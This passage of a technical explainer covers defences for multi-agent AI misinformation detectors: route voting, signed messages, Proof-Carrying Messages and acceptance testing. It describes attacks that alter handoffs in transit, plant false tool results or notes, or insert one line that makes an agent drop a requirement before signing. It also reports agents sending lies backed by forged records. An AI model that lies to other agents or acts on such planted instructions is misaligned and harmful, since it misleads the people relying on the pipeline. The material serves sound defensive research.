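With five routes, at least three must agree. The receiver then takes the text from any route whose copy matches the majority hash. A route that doesn't deliver in time still counts towards the total, k, so an attacker can't gain a majority by blocking the honest routes.

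Suppose an attacker controls two of the five routes and changes "denies" to "confirms" on both. Those two routes report the altered message's hash, and the other three report the original's, so the original wins three to two. Three routes carry the full text, so at least one of them is honest, and the receiver recovers the correct sentence. To have an altered text accepted, the attacker would have to find one with the same hash as the original, which is practically impossible with SHA-256, the hash function MIRROR uses.

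An attacker could also resend an old message, such as Tuesday's version of a page that the newspaper corrected on Wednesday. The sender can prevent this by adding a sequence number and the time to the message before calculating the hash.

### Five routes through three companies

The vote protects the message only if the routes can fail separately. If several belong to one company, an intruder in that company's systems controls them all. Lun and colleagues therefore group together all routes that share a point of failure. If an attacker takes over certain groups, the message is safe only when

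number of routes in those groups < k / 2

Suppose company A carries two routes, company B carries two and company C carries one. The limit is 5 / 2 = 2.5, so the message survives an attack on any one company but not on any two.

| Arrangement | Who alters the message | Votes for altered text | Votes for original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | A | 2 | 3 | Receiver accepts the original |
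| 2, 2, 1 | C | 1 | 4 | Receiver accepts the original |
| 2, 2, 1 | A and C | 3 | 2 | Receiver accepts the altered text |
| 2, 2, 1 | A, while C is out of service | 2 | 2 | No majority, so the receiver rejects the message |
| All five through A | A | 5 | 0 | Receiver accepts the altered text |

With all five routes through company A, the altered message wins unanimously. Fifty routes through A would be no better.

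By the same rule, three routes through three companies would also survive an attack on any one company, with less traffic. The extra two routes help when individual connections fail, because the message still arrives if any two of the five routes fail. To survive an attack on any two companies, a builder would need at least five companies with one route each.

The fourth row shows that outages use up the same margin as attacks. If the missing message is the water authority's denial, the pipeline must report that it couldn't check part of the article. Otherwise, MIRROR would have turned attempted tampering into a lost message.

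A builder can check the company names before switching the system on, but can't always find out which suppliers those companies rely on. If A and B both rent their servers from the same cloud company, four routes may depend on that company and only C's route may be separate. An intruder in the cloud company's systems could then outvote C.

### MIRROR against an AI judge

Lun and colleagues ran the agent-in-the-middle attack on AutoGen and Camel in four arrangements, using 707 science questions and 591 programming tasks. They compared MIRROR with a language model that reads each message and blocks suspicious ones. An attack counted as successful if it made the final output wrong. MIRROR used five routes, and its figures are for an attacker who controls one or two of them. The table shows averages over the four arrangements.

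| Toolkit and task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AI judge | Harmless outputs blocked by AI judge | Attack success, MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, science questions | 60.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, both programming sets | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Camel, science questions | 30.2% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Camel, MBPP programming set | 27.5% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0% |
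| Camel, HumanEval programming set | 37.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% | 0% |

MIRROR's attack success rates of zero follow from its design, because two dishonest routes can't outvote three honest ones. Any other result would have meant a programming error. When the attacker controlled three routes, every attack succeeded.

The AI judge stopped almost as many attacks, but it also blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs with Camel, though none with AutoGen. In a separate test on MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge stopped only some of the attacks and raised token use to 35 times that of the undefended system. MIRROR added no tokens, because it compares hashes without reading the message.

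The experiment didn't test whether routes fail independently, because all five ran inside one program and shared one backend, and the researchers chose which ones the attacker controlled. By MIRROR's rule, this set-up counts as a single group and offers no real protection. The test shows that the voting software works, but not whether a builder can buy five independent routes or how often copies the attacker hadn't touched would disagree. Such copies of a real web page could differ if one gateway changed a line break or the encoding of an accented letter.

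MIRROR and an AI judge also detect different problems. If the crawler collects a planted comment from the Eastmere page, MIRROR will deliver it because the comment hasn't changed on the way, but an AI judge might detect it.

### The cost compared with signatures

A digital signature protects a message without a vote. The gateway can still change the text, but it can't produce a matching signature without the sender's secret key, so one route is enough. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that signatures give a stronger guarantee than voting and recommend them wherever a system for managing keys already exists, but they didn't test the two methods against each other.

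Signing and checking messages takes very little time. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured 0.023 milliseconds to sign a short message and 0.067 to check the signature, or about 3 milliseconds to do both for all 32 labelled chunks of the Eastmere page. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), using a different method, reported about 0.2 milliseconds per message, compared with network delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds.

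MIRROR's overhead is also modest. For an article of 9,700 bytes, five routes would carry three copies and five 32-byte hashes, or about 29,000 bytes. A signed copy would take about 9,800 bytes. Lun and colleagues didn't measure the added delay, but the receiver has to wait for responses from at least three routes.

Most of the effort goes into setting up and maintaining each system. MIRROR requires accounts with several companies, and someone has to check that those companies don't depend on one another. Signatures require a secret key for each agent, safe storage and a way to replace keys. A team that runs a crawler, a manager, a verifier and a judge can look after four keys more easily than it can find five independent routes. MIRROR makes more sense when different organizations run the agents and can't agree on how to manage keys. It can also recover the original text from an honest route,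 whereas a receiver that finds a bad signature has to ask for another copy.

Neither method protects calls the verifier makes to a language model through a relay unless the model company signs its answers or sends them over several routes. Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no model company offered a cryptographic check on what a relay delivers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes AEGIS, which runs the relay in a sealed part of a processor that the customer's software can check before it sends any text. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of relay attack in the paper's tests, but the relay's operator has to install it. A builder who doesn't need a relay can connect directly to the model company, so that no intermediary can decrypt the verdict.

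## Signed messages and what they cannot guarantee

A signature lets the receiver detect changes made to a message after it was signed, but not changes made earlier. If the crawler loses the water authority's denial before it signs the chunk, the incomplete text arrives with a valid signature.

### How signing and checking work

Each agent's software holds a secret key, which makes signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which checks them. The manager needs the crawler's public key in advance from a source it trusts, because an attacker who could substitute another key could pose as the crawler. A signed chunk then travels like this:

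1. The crawler's software puts the message into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces. Otherwise two programs might write the same data differently, and the check would fail on an untouched message.
2. The software calculates the signature from the secret key and every byte of the message.
3. It sends the message and the signature to the manager.
4. The manager's software puts the message into the same standard form and checks the signature with the crawler's public key. A single changed character makes the check fail.
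5. The software also checks that the message names this manager as its recipient, is recent and hasn't arrived before. An attacker could otherwise resend a genuine message with its genuine signature.
6. Only then does the language model receive the text.

The secret key should never appear in the language model's input, because a planted instruction might cause the model to output the key. Ordinary software can do all the signing and checking.

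Some systems use one shared key both to make and to check the codes. This is simpler, but any agent that can check a message can also forge one. With separate key pairs, the verifier can check the crawler's signature but cannot sign as the crawler. The verifier can still check the signature after the message has passed through the manager, a queue and a log.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol covers

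Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, defines how agents find each other and exchange messages. Each agent publishes an agent card, which lists its address, abilities and how to log in. *A2A Protocol*, an online reference that quotes version 1.0, reports that agents in production must use encrypted connections and that servers must authenticate every request.

In version 1.0, agents may also sign their cards, and clients should check any signature they find, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that someone who replaces a card can send calls to another host or remove a login requirement. In a misinformation detector, an attacker could forge the verifier's card to send every chunk to an impostor that reports no problems.

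A signed card doesn't protect the messages that follow. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen et al.) notes that A2A defines no fields for checking whether a message has changed, so a builder who wants signed chunks has to add the signatures separately. *Confidential Agent Messaging*, a draft proposal from August 2026, would put A2A messages in a signed envelope that includes a stated purpose and an expiry time, and would require receivers to check the signature.

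The security organization OWASP includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07) in its 2026 list of risks for agentic applications. Lumar's *A2A agent card* describes an automated check for this risk that flags cards with unencrypted addresses. The scan doesn't test whether messages between running agents can be altered, so a detector could pass it without signing any chunks.

### How "Signed but Not Safe" tested handoffs

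Chen and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, is the most detailed test of what signing messages adds to a handoff. Its tasks were synthetic business decisions about IT access, finance and suppliers, not fact-checks.

In each of 48 tasks, a coordinating agent read a fictional request containing two mandatory requirements, some preferences and several irrelevant sentences. For example, one request required a supplier's network access to be off whenever a security review was on. The coordinating agent passed the requirements to two workers, which proposed settings, and to a merging agent, which made the final decision. The preferences always conflicted with one of the requirements, so agents that lost that requirement were likely to violate it.

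The researchers compared five forms of handoff:

| Handoff | What the other agents receive | Check on the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | A written summary | None |
| Structured | Requirements and preferences in separate fields | None |
| Structured, with AI checker | The same fields | A language model can object |
| Unsigned list | An exact quote of each requirement, with a rule that code can test | Code tests every rule |
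| Signed list | The same list with a signature | Code tests the signature and every rule |

For both lists, software first discarded any quote that didn't appear word for word in the request. When a check on the final decision found a problem, the merging agent had one chance to correct it. If the problem remained, the system abstained, taking no action. A bad signature made the system abstain at once.

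Every task ran under five conditions. One had no interference. In another, a language model shortened the handoff to at most 120 words. The other three were attacks. In the first, software weakened or removed a requirement in transit between agents. In the second, one worker received a false tool result indicating that the requester had changed the requirement. In the third, the merging agent received a false note that the requirement was only advisory.

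The table shows how often the system carried out an unsafe decision, meaning one that broke a requirement. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Handoff | No interference | Shortened | Altered in transit | False tool result | False note to merging agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
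| Structured, with AI checker | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned list | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed list | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |

### What the signature added

Across the three attacks, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with structured handoffs to 9.0% with signed lists. Much of that improvement came from testing decisions with code, since unsigned lists did just as well in every condition except tampering in transit. Under tampering, the signature cut unsafe decisions from 79.2% to zero, because without it the code tested each decision against the attacker's version of the requirement.

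The zero follows from the design, because the attacker didn't have the key. Chen and colleagues ran the experiment with a shared key, then rechecked all 832 stored lists with a separate key pair for the coordinating agent in each run, and every result stayed the same. With the new signatures, verification also correctly failed in all 900 tests with one altered byte and all 600 tests with another agent's key.

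Two other open models benefited less from the signed lists. With structured handoffs and no interference, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions in 2.8% of 36 tasks and gemma-4-12b in 8.3%. With signed lists, the rates rose to 11.1% and 16.7%, because the code enforced requirements that the coordinating agent had copied incorrectly. When an attacker altered the handoff, the models made unsafe decisions in 83.3% and 100% of tasks with structured handoffs, and in none with signed lists. For a model that usually keeps to its requirements, the reason to sign is therefore to protect against tampering. The study didn't include any of the leading models of late 2026.

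### The cost in refusals

The signed system avoided unsafe decisions under tampering by abstaining. It abstained in 97.9% of the tampered runs and failed for other reasons in the remaining 2.1%, so it completed no task correctly. Structured handoffs produced a correct decision in 8.3% of the same runs.

Without interference, the signed system still abstained in 39.6% of runs. It reached a correct decision in 43.8%, the same share as with structured handoffs. The lists therefore stopped many bad decisions but didn't increase the share of correct ones.

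Refusing a doubtful payment is often right, but a misinformation detector that refuses a message with a failed signature leaves the reader without a verdict, which may be all that someone spreading a rumour wants. When a signature fails, the manager should ask the crawler for another copy, preferably over a different connection. If that copy fails too, the manager should tell the reader that it couldn't check part of the page.

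Signature checks also fail after harmless changes, such as when the manager shortens a signed chunk accurately. In the experiment, shortening caused the signed system to reject only 2.1% of lists, but the model doing the shortening had instructions to keep the format. Such failures are another reason for the manager to forward the original and put its own comments in a separate message.

### Checking with code or with another model

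Chen and colleagues also compared the code with an AI checker on the same decisions. Under the two attacks that used false tool results and notes, the merging agent's first decision broke a requirement 61 times. The code caught 78.7% of these decisions, and the AI checker caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions made without an attack, the code's false alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the AI checker's.

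The code's misses came from faulty lists. Only 80.9% of Qwen3-8B's lists correctly captured the requirement under attack. When the researchers supplied perfect lists, unsafe decisions fell to zero in every condition, and correct decisions without interference rose from 43.8% to 60.4%.

This comparison favours code because every requirement was a rule about a few numbers. Code can test whether a supplier's network access is off, but it can't determine whether a paragraph rebuts a rumour or repeats it. A misinformation detector can use code to check signatures, chunk counts and exact quotes, and a language model to judge meaning. Chen and colleagues tested only one set of instructions for their AI checker, so a better model or better instructions might narrow the gap.

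### One line read before signing

The researchers then attacked the step before signing. They added one line to the request. This line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the coordinating agent to leave it out. The agent read the line and wrote its list, which the software then signed. The table shows unsafe decisions.

| Model | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, added line | Structured handoff, added line |
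|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 72.2% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

Whenever the signed systems made an unsafe decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the software signed it, and all the signatures were valid. The check for exact quotes didn't stop the attack either, because the attacker's line was part of the request and the agent could quote it word for word.

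Like the coordinating agent, a crawler reads text that other people control and signs its own copy. Suppose an intruder edits the Eastmere article to state that the water authority "confirms" the poisoning, and the crawler copies the sentence accurately and signs it. The manager's check shows that the crawler sent those words and that nobody has changed them since, but it can't show that the water authority said them.

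The same problem can occur without an attacker. In the earlier example, the crawler cut the article every 60 words and produced a chunk beginning "chemicals from the fire reached the reservoir". A signature on that chunk would be valid despite the bad cut, and every later agent could prove that it had passed on the misleading text unchanged. This fits Paul and Nandy's earlier result, in which signing stopped most attacks through messages but none of those through documents.

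Builders can have the crawler sign the raw page on arrival, before it extracts or cuts anything. An auditor could then compare the signed page with the signed chunks and find the missing "denies". This would expose the crawler's mistakes, but not a false page that the website sent.

### Checks before signing

Chen and colleagues propose a set of checks to run after writing a list and before signing it. They tested six of these checks in software that does not sign the list if any check fails. For example, the software looks for words such as "must" in the request and checks that the list covers each sentence that contains one. It also keeps the user's words separate from text that someone else supplied.

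On the recorded attacks, these checks stopped every unsafe decision in all three models. The search for uncovered requirements accounted for most of this effect, while separating the user's words from other text changed no results. The checks also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Of the 22 refused with Qwen3-8B, 7 would otherwise have led to unsafe decisions, 11 would have failed or ended in abstention, and only 4 would have led to correct decisions.

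This is a best case, because the researchers took some of the software's word lists from the attacks they tested it on. An attacker who used other words might get through.

A crawler could make a similar check before signing its chunks. It could search the saved page for words such as "denies", "false" and "correction", and refuse to sign if the chunks omit a sentence containing one of them. That would catch the lost denial on the Eastmere page, but it would also raise false alarms over advertisements and links to other stories, and miss a denial phrased as "the water is safe to drink". Nobody has tested such a check on news pages.

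### Tying a claim to a record

An ordinary signature shows who made a statement, which doesn't help if that agent is lying or mistaken. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, in which an agent must support certain claims with records it couldn't have written itself.

A separate service, the signer, holds all the keys and keeps a log of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit. For important actions, another program does the work and reports the result to the signer, so the signer doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the relevant records, and the signer signs the message and records together.

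The receiver also has to know that a record really belongs to the log. The signer therefore hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it signs. To prove that a record is in a log of n records, the agent needs to supply at most

⌈log₂ n⌉

other hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 records, that is ten. The receiver combines them with the record's own hash and checks that the result equals the signed one.

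The receiver then gives each claim one of three results. A claim is proven if a record from someone other than the agent supports it. It is unproven if it rests on the agent's word or the evidence doesn't settle it. It fails if it is malformed, its evidence is invalid, or the records don't support it.

The protocol's first version allows only four kinds of claim: that a software test passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a particular file. A crawler could use the last two to prove that it connected to the Eastmere news site and saved a file with a certain hash. But the crawler chooses what to write in the file, so it could fetch the real page, save an altered one, and still prove both claims. To close this gap, the program that fetches the page would have to record a hash of what the site returned, and the protocol would need a new kind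 of claim for that hash.

### How many false claims got through

Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages from real runs of the software, and 712 of those messages contained lies. Some lies described events that never happened, and others used forged records, old messages or expired permissions. The table shows how many of these lies a receiver would accept with each form of protection.

| Protection | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
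|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | 712 |
| Messages signed with the sender's key, with checks for repeats | 682 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

Signing with the sender's own key caught little besides repeated messages, because a lying sender can sign its lies. Proof-Carrying Messages rejected 626 lies and marked another 76 as unproven. A receiver that accepts unproven messages would lose much of the benefit.

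The ten accepted lies all used evidence that was true but out of date. In five of them, the agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. A crawler could similarly cite an outdated copy of the Eastmere article. The receiver can limit this by refusing old records, but a record of a past event cannot prove that nothing has changed since.

Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, and modelled the competing protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. An earlier version of Ghosh's protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh fixed some of its weaknesses before the final test. The result of 10 is therefore likely better than the protocol would achieve against lies Ghosh hadn't thought of. None of the claims concerned the truth of a news story.

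The receiver found 76 of 78 claims from honest senders proven. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a website that returned an error page, and the system treated this as a failure. This would matter to a crawler because many sites refuse AI agents with an error code. Checking a message took about a millisecond, but the sender had to wait about a second for the log to update.

### When the signers are compromised

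Proof-Carrying Messages depend on an honest signer. Anyone who steals the signer's key can sign false records as well as false messages. One response is to require signatures from several people or services that hold their keys separately.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, calculate how many signers an attacker must control under such a rule. If each Q is a group of signers whose joint approval is enough, the number is the size of the smallest group:

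κ = min |Q|

Let κ be the smallest number of signers who can approve a claim. It is 1 if one signature is enough, and 2 if any two of three signers can approve. In a test with Llama 4 Maverick on 80 synthetic tasks, attackers who controlled κ signers always got a false claim acted on, and those who controlled fewer never did. The software checked the signatures correctly each time, but it had no way to check whether the claim was true.

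The calculation assumes that honest signers never sign false claims. Chen and colleagues' added line shows how easily that assumption can fail, because an honest agent signed whatever the attacker had persuaded it to write. Two crawlers with separate keys would both sign the altered Eastmere article if the website sent it to both of them. A second signature is more useful if the second signer checks a different source, such as an archived copy of the page or the water authority's website.

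Zhu and colleagues also found that language models are poor at enforcing signature rules themselves. When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still issued requests to proceed in 52.1% and 54.2% of cases, respectively. Ordinary software blocked all of these requests.

Telling a model that a message carries a valid signature can also mislead it. In another of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claims came with authenticated approval. They acted on true claims more often by about the same amount, so the approval made them more likely to act on claims without making them better at spotting false ones. A later experiment that showed only the sender's verified identity found no such increase. It is still safer to let software check signatures and to leave phrases such as "verified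 message" out of the text the verifier's model reads.

### A signed message for the water authority's denial

The invented message below carries the second chunk of the Eastmere article from the crawler to the manager. Its page hash and signature are shortened.

```json
{
  "message_id": "eastmere-0002",
  "from": "crawler-1",
  "to": "manager-1",
  "sent": "2026-12-02T14:05:09Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-02T14:10:09Z",
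  "page": "eastmere-tap-water",
  "page_hash": "sha256:7c1e...",
  "chunk": 2,
  "chunks_total": 32,
  "start": 55,
  "end": 84,
  "label": "Article, part 2 of 2",
  "headline": "Is Eastmere's tap water safe after the paint factory fire?",
  "text": "The water authority denies that chemicals from the fire reached the reservoir. Its staff tested the water twice and found nothing, and the reservoir is upstream of the factory.",
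  "changes": "none",
  "key": "crawler-1-key-3",
  "signature": "mX4q..."
}
```

The signature covers every other field. If it covered only the text, an attacker could relabel the denial as a reader comment or change the total number of chunks from 32 to 31 to hide a missing one.

| Field | Errors it helps to detect | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `signature`, `key` | Any change after signing, and messages from anyone without the crawler's key | Changes before signing, and messages signed with a stolen key |
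| `from`, `to` | A message sent under another agent's name or redirected to the wrong agent | An honest crawler that misread the page |
| `message_id` | The same message arriving twice | The same false text in a new message |
| `sent`, `expires` | An old message that someone resends later | A page that was already out of date when the crawler fetched it |
| `page`, `page_hash` | A chunk matched to the wrong page, or a saved page that has changed | A false or altered page that the website sent |
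| `chunk`, `chunks_total` | A chunk that went missing after the crawler counted them | A paragraph that the crawler never extracted |
| `start`, `end` | Gaps between chunks | A cut in a misleading place |
| `label`, `headline` | A comment presented as part of the article, if the change came after signing | A wrong label from the crawler |
| `text` | "Denies" changed to "confirms" in transit, through the signature | False statements, slanted wording and planted instructions |
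| `changes` | A translation or summary that the crawler has declared | A change that the crawler made without declaring it |

Some of these fields work only if the receiver has something to compare them with. The page hash is useful only to someone who can open the saved page from the crawler's capture record. The manager can use the chunk total to detect a missing chunk only if at least one other chunk arrives. If an attacker blocks all 32, the manager needs another source to show that it should have received the page.

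The manager should forward the crawler's signed message whole, inside a signed message of its own. The verifier can then check both signatures and see whether the manager changed the text. If the manager signed only a fresh copy, the verifier would have to trust that the manager had copied it correctly.

The verifier's reply also needs a signature, and the signed reply should include the chunk's identifier and a hash of the chunk's text. A signed reply that contained only "no misinformation found" would be valid for any chunk. An attacker could then take the verifier's genuine reply about the water authority's denial and attach it to the chunk with the rumour.

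## Checking the verdict and testing the whole pipeline

In Aldahoul and Zaki's plugin, the judge agent compares the verifier's verdict with the manager's notice to the reader. The two can agree and still be wrong, so a builder also has to test the pipeline on pages whose correct verdicts are known.

### What the judge agent accepts

The judge accepts two combinations of outputs and flags everything else, including any chunk that never reached the verifier.

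| Verifier's result | Manager's output | Judge's response |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Warns the reader | Accepts |
| No misinformation | Presents the text as verified | Accepts |
| Misinformation | Presents the text as verified | Flags |
| No misinformation | Warns the reader | Flags |
| Either | Nothing | Flags |
| None, because the chunk never arrived | Anything | Flags |

The judge can therefore catch a manager that drops or reverses a verdict. But it doesn't compare either output with the web page, so it accepts a wrong verdict that the manager reports correctly. Suppose someone changes "denies" to "confirms" in the water authority's statement before the chunk reaches the verifier. The verifier flags the altered sentence because it matches the rumour, the manager warns the reader, and the judge accepts the result. If an attacker instead disguises the rumour so that it matches no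 stored headline, the manager presents it as verified, and the judge accepts that too.

Aldahoul and Zaki list a failure to detect misinformation as one possible cause of a discrepancy. But under their rule, a wrong verdict causes a discrepancy only if the manager also fails to pass it on correctly. If the manager reverses the wrong verdict, the reader gets the right answer by accident and the judge flags a discrepancy.

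Because the status field is unclear, another risk is that the manager and the judge both read "True" the wrong way round and so agree on every reversed verdict. The rule also doesn't cover a page with 32 chunks and a single notice. "Verified" is too strong a word for text that matched none of 5,000 headlines. The notice should say that the detector found no match with a known false claim.

To catch wrong verdicts, a judge needs information that the verifier didn't have. For a sample of chunks, it could give a different language model the whole article from the crawler's saved copy and compare the verdicts. This might expose chunks that were cut badly or altered.

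### How many warnings would be right

A detector that performs well in a test can still give mostly wrong warnings on ordinary pages, because so much of their text is true. If p is the share of chunks that are false, s the share of false chunks that the detector catches, and f the share of true chunks that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

On multiple-choice questions, the plugin's verifier correctly judged 97.38% of false items and 89.85% of true items, so s is 0.9738 and f is 0.1015. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 chunks are false and all 20 repeat headlines in the database. The detector would flag 20 × 0.9738 ≈ 19.5 false chunks and 980 × 0.1015 ≈ 99.5 true ones. Only about one in six of its 119 alerts would be correct.

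| False chunks per 1,000 | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 101.3 | 2% |
| 20 | 19.5 | 99.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 97.4 | 91.4 | 52% |
| 714, the proportion in Aldahoul and Zaki's test | 695.6 | 29.0 | 96% |

If 20 of every 1,000 chunks are false, catching all of them would raise the share of correct alerts only from 16.4% to 16.7%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from about 10% to 2%. For 90% to be correct, it would have to fall to about 0.2%.

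Errors also add up across a page. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page of n true chunks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A page of ten true chunks would have a 1 − 0.8985¹⁰ ≈ 66% chance of a false alarm, and a page of 32 would have a 97% chance. Even at 95.15%, the best result on true text with OpenAI's embedding model, the chance for ten chunks would be 39%.

Chunks from the same page share a subject, so their errors probably aren't independent. False alarms would then cluster on fewer pages, although the average number per chunk would stay the same. The false-alarm rate may also differ on real pages. The true test items came from headlines that fact-checkers had investigated, and these probably resemble rumours more than a football report does. But a page that corrects a rumour may resemble it more closely than those headlines do.

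A second check before any warning goes out would take fairly little computation, since it would only examine the 119 alerts. It could use a stronger model and read each article in full.

### Two tests of complete systems

Tyagi, Singh and Cherifi (2025), in *MAVS*, tested a complete detector under attack. Its four agents work in parallel. One analyses how a story spreads through retweets, and the others look up published fact-checks, compare the story with related articles and assess its emotional tone. A weighted formula combines their scores. The system was 97.6% accurate on stories labelled by PolitiFact. When the researchers added bots imitating ordinary users to the retweet data, accuracy fell to 74.19%.

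Under attack, the system raised no false alarms but caught only 20 of the 36 fake stories. These figures imply a test set of 62 stories. One error in 62 would give 98.4% accuracy and two would give 96.8%, so the original 97.6% must come from a different set or an average of several. The 23-percentage-point drop is therefore only approximate.

The retweet agent on its own labelled every story real after the attack, so the other agents preserved some of the system's ability to detect fakes. But the agent that looks up fact-checks may have had an unfair advantage, because it could have found the same PolitiFact verdicts that supplied the test labels. The attack also changed the data that one agent reads, not the messages between agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well MAVS would work if those messages were tampered with.

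Arya and colleagues tested their system, RealTiCheck, under more realistic conditions but without an attacker. RealTiCheck searches the web for news about a claim, has language models judge each piece of evidence, and calls the claim supported if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. Seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 recent claims over six days, using the evidence available at the time.

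With the threshold at 75%, RealTiCheck's precision was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of the claims it called supported. Its best F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 0.83, with the threshold at 25%. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the F1 score reached 0.87. All three figures are for supported claims, but a detector that warns readers about falsehoods also needs good results on unsupported ones.

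On existing benchmarks, using only mainstream news as evidence improved the average F1 score across verdicts by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. A simple majority vote often did worse than a threshold chosen for the task. The filters and the threshold are therefore worth testing as part of the system, because changing either can alter the results as much as changing the model.

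### Building an acceptance test

An acceptance test is a set of checks that a system must pass before people start using it. For a crawler, manager and verifier, it could start with saved copies of several kinds of page:

- pages that repeat a falsehood in the database
- pages that report a known falsehood and correct it
- pages with a new falsehood that isn't in the database
- true pages on a wide range of subjects
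- pages that the crawler can't read, or can read only in part

The third group matters because fact-checkers often choose different claims to check. Arya and colleagues cite a finding that only 6.5% of claims matched between Snopes and PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022. For the last group, the detector should report that it couldn't check the page or part of it.

On each test page, the builder should mark the sentences that determine the right verdict, such as the water authority's denial. The test set should include pages where losing a single marked sentence changes the verdict, much as losing one requirement changed the outcome in Chen and colleagues' tests of signed handoffs.

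Each page should go through the pipeline twice without interference, then once for each attack. An attack might change a word between the crawler and the manager, plant a comment, or put a forged report among the evidence. Because each attacked run differs from the clean runs only in the attack, the builder can link a changed verdict to it. Comparing the two clean runs shows how often verdicts change by chance.

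| Measure | How to calculate it | Example of a failure on the Eastmere page |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Key sentences that arrive ÷ key sentences on the page | The denial stays behind a "read more" button |
| Fidelity | Key sentences that keep their meaning, speaker and qualifiers ÷ key sentences that arrive | "Denies" ends up in a different chunk from the rest of the sentence |
| Changed verdicts | Verdicts that are right in the clean run but wrong under attack ÷ verdicts that are right in the clean run | The denial passes as harmless until someone alters it |
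| False alarms | True or corrective pages that lead to a warning ÷ all such pages | The reader gets a warning about the unaltered denial |
| Abstentions | Pages that get no verdict ÷ all pages | One chunk fails its signature check, and the manager gives up on the page |

The builder should measure completeness and fidelity after every handoff, because the final result can be good even when a handoff lost something that happened not to matter on that page. The other three measures apply to the verifier's verdicts and again to the notices that readers receive.

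The attack success rate and the drop in overall accuracy can differ for the same attack. Suppose the detector judges 170 of 200 pages correctly without interference. Under attack, 34 of those 170 verdicts become wrong, while 4 of the other 30 become right. The attack success rate is 34 / 170, or 20%, but accuracy falls by 15 percentage points, from 85% to 70%.

Evaluations need to include abstentions alongside errors, because a detector that abstains on every page never gives a wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues reported correct decisions as well as unsafe ones so that "abstention cannot masquerade as safety".

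They also fixed their hypotheses and rules before running any model. A builder should likewise choose the pass marks before seeing the results, and make the test large enough to support them. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent true chunks, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would therefore take 1,500 true chunks without a false alarm.

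### Finding the step that failed

Suppose the plugin wrongly warns readers about the water authority's denial. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an error like this from the step that caused it, which may have come much earlier. To find that step, the builder can replay the run, give one step a correct input and let the later steps run as usual.

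| Correct input | Result of the replay | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The full extracted text, before the crawler cuts it | The wrong warning appears again | The fault lies in the cutting or later |
| The complete denial in one chunk, given to the manager | No warning | The fault lies before the manager |
| The same chunk, given to the verifier | No warning | The verifier can recognise this denial |

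The first two results show that either the crawler cut the text badly or the chunk changed on its way to the manager. Comparing the crawler's saved chunk with the manager's copy would show which happened. Chen and colleagues used the same approach when they gave their agents perfect lists of requirements and unsafe decisions disappeared, which showed that the remaining errors came from the step that wrote the lists.

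*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* gives a formal version of this idea. For each step t, let Δₜ be 1 if correcting that step would turn the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that would do so:

t* = min { t : Δₜ = 1 }

A run can have more than one fault. If the crawler cuts the denial badly and the verifier would have misjudged even the complete sentence, correcting the cut alone won't remove the warning. The replays will reveal the verifier's fault first, and the builder will find the bad cut only after fixing the verifier and repeating the test. Each replay should also be run several times, like the other comparisons.

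Automated tools for tracing failures are still unreliable. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three AI systems that answer questions, browse the web or fix software. Experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The researchers then had an AI agent attempt the same task, varying how much information it received. In the results below, that agent had the correct answer to the original task.

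| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log, with inputs and system details | 66% | 30% |
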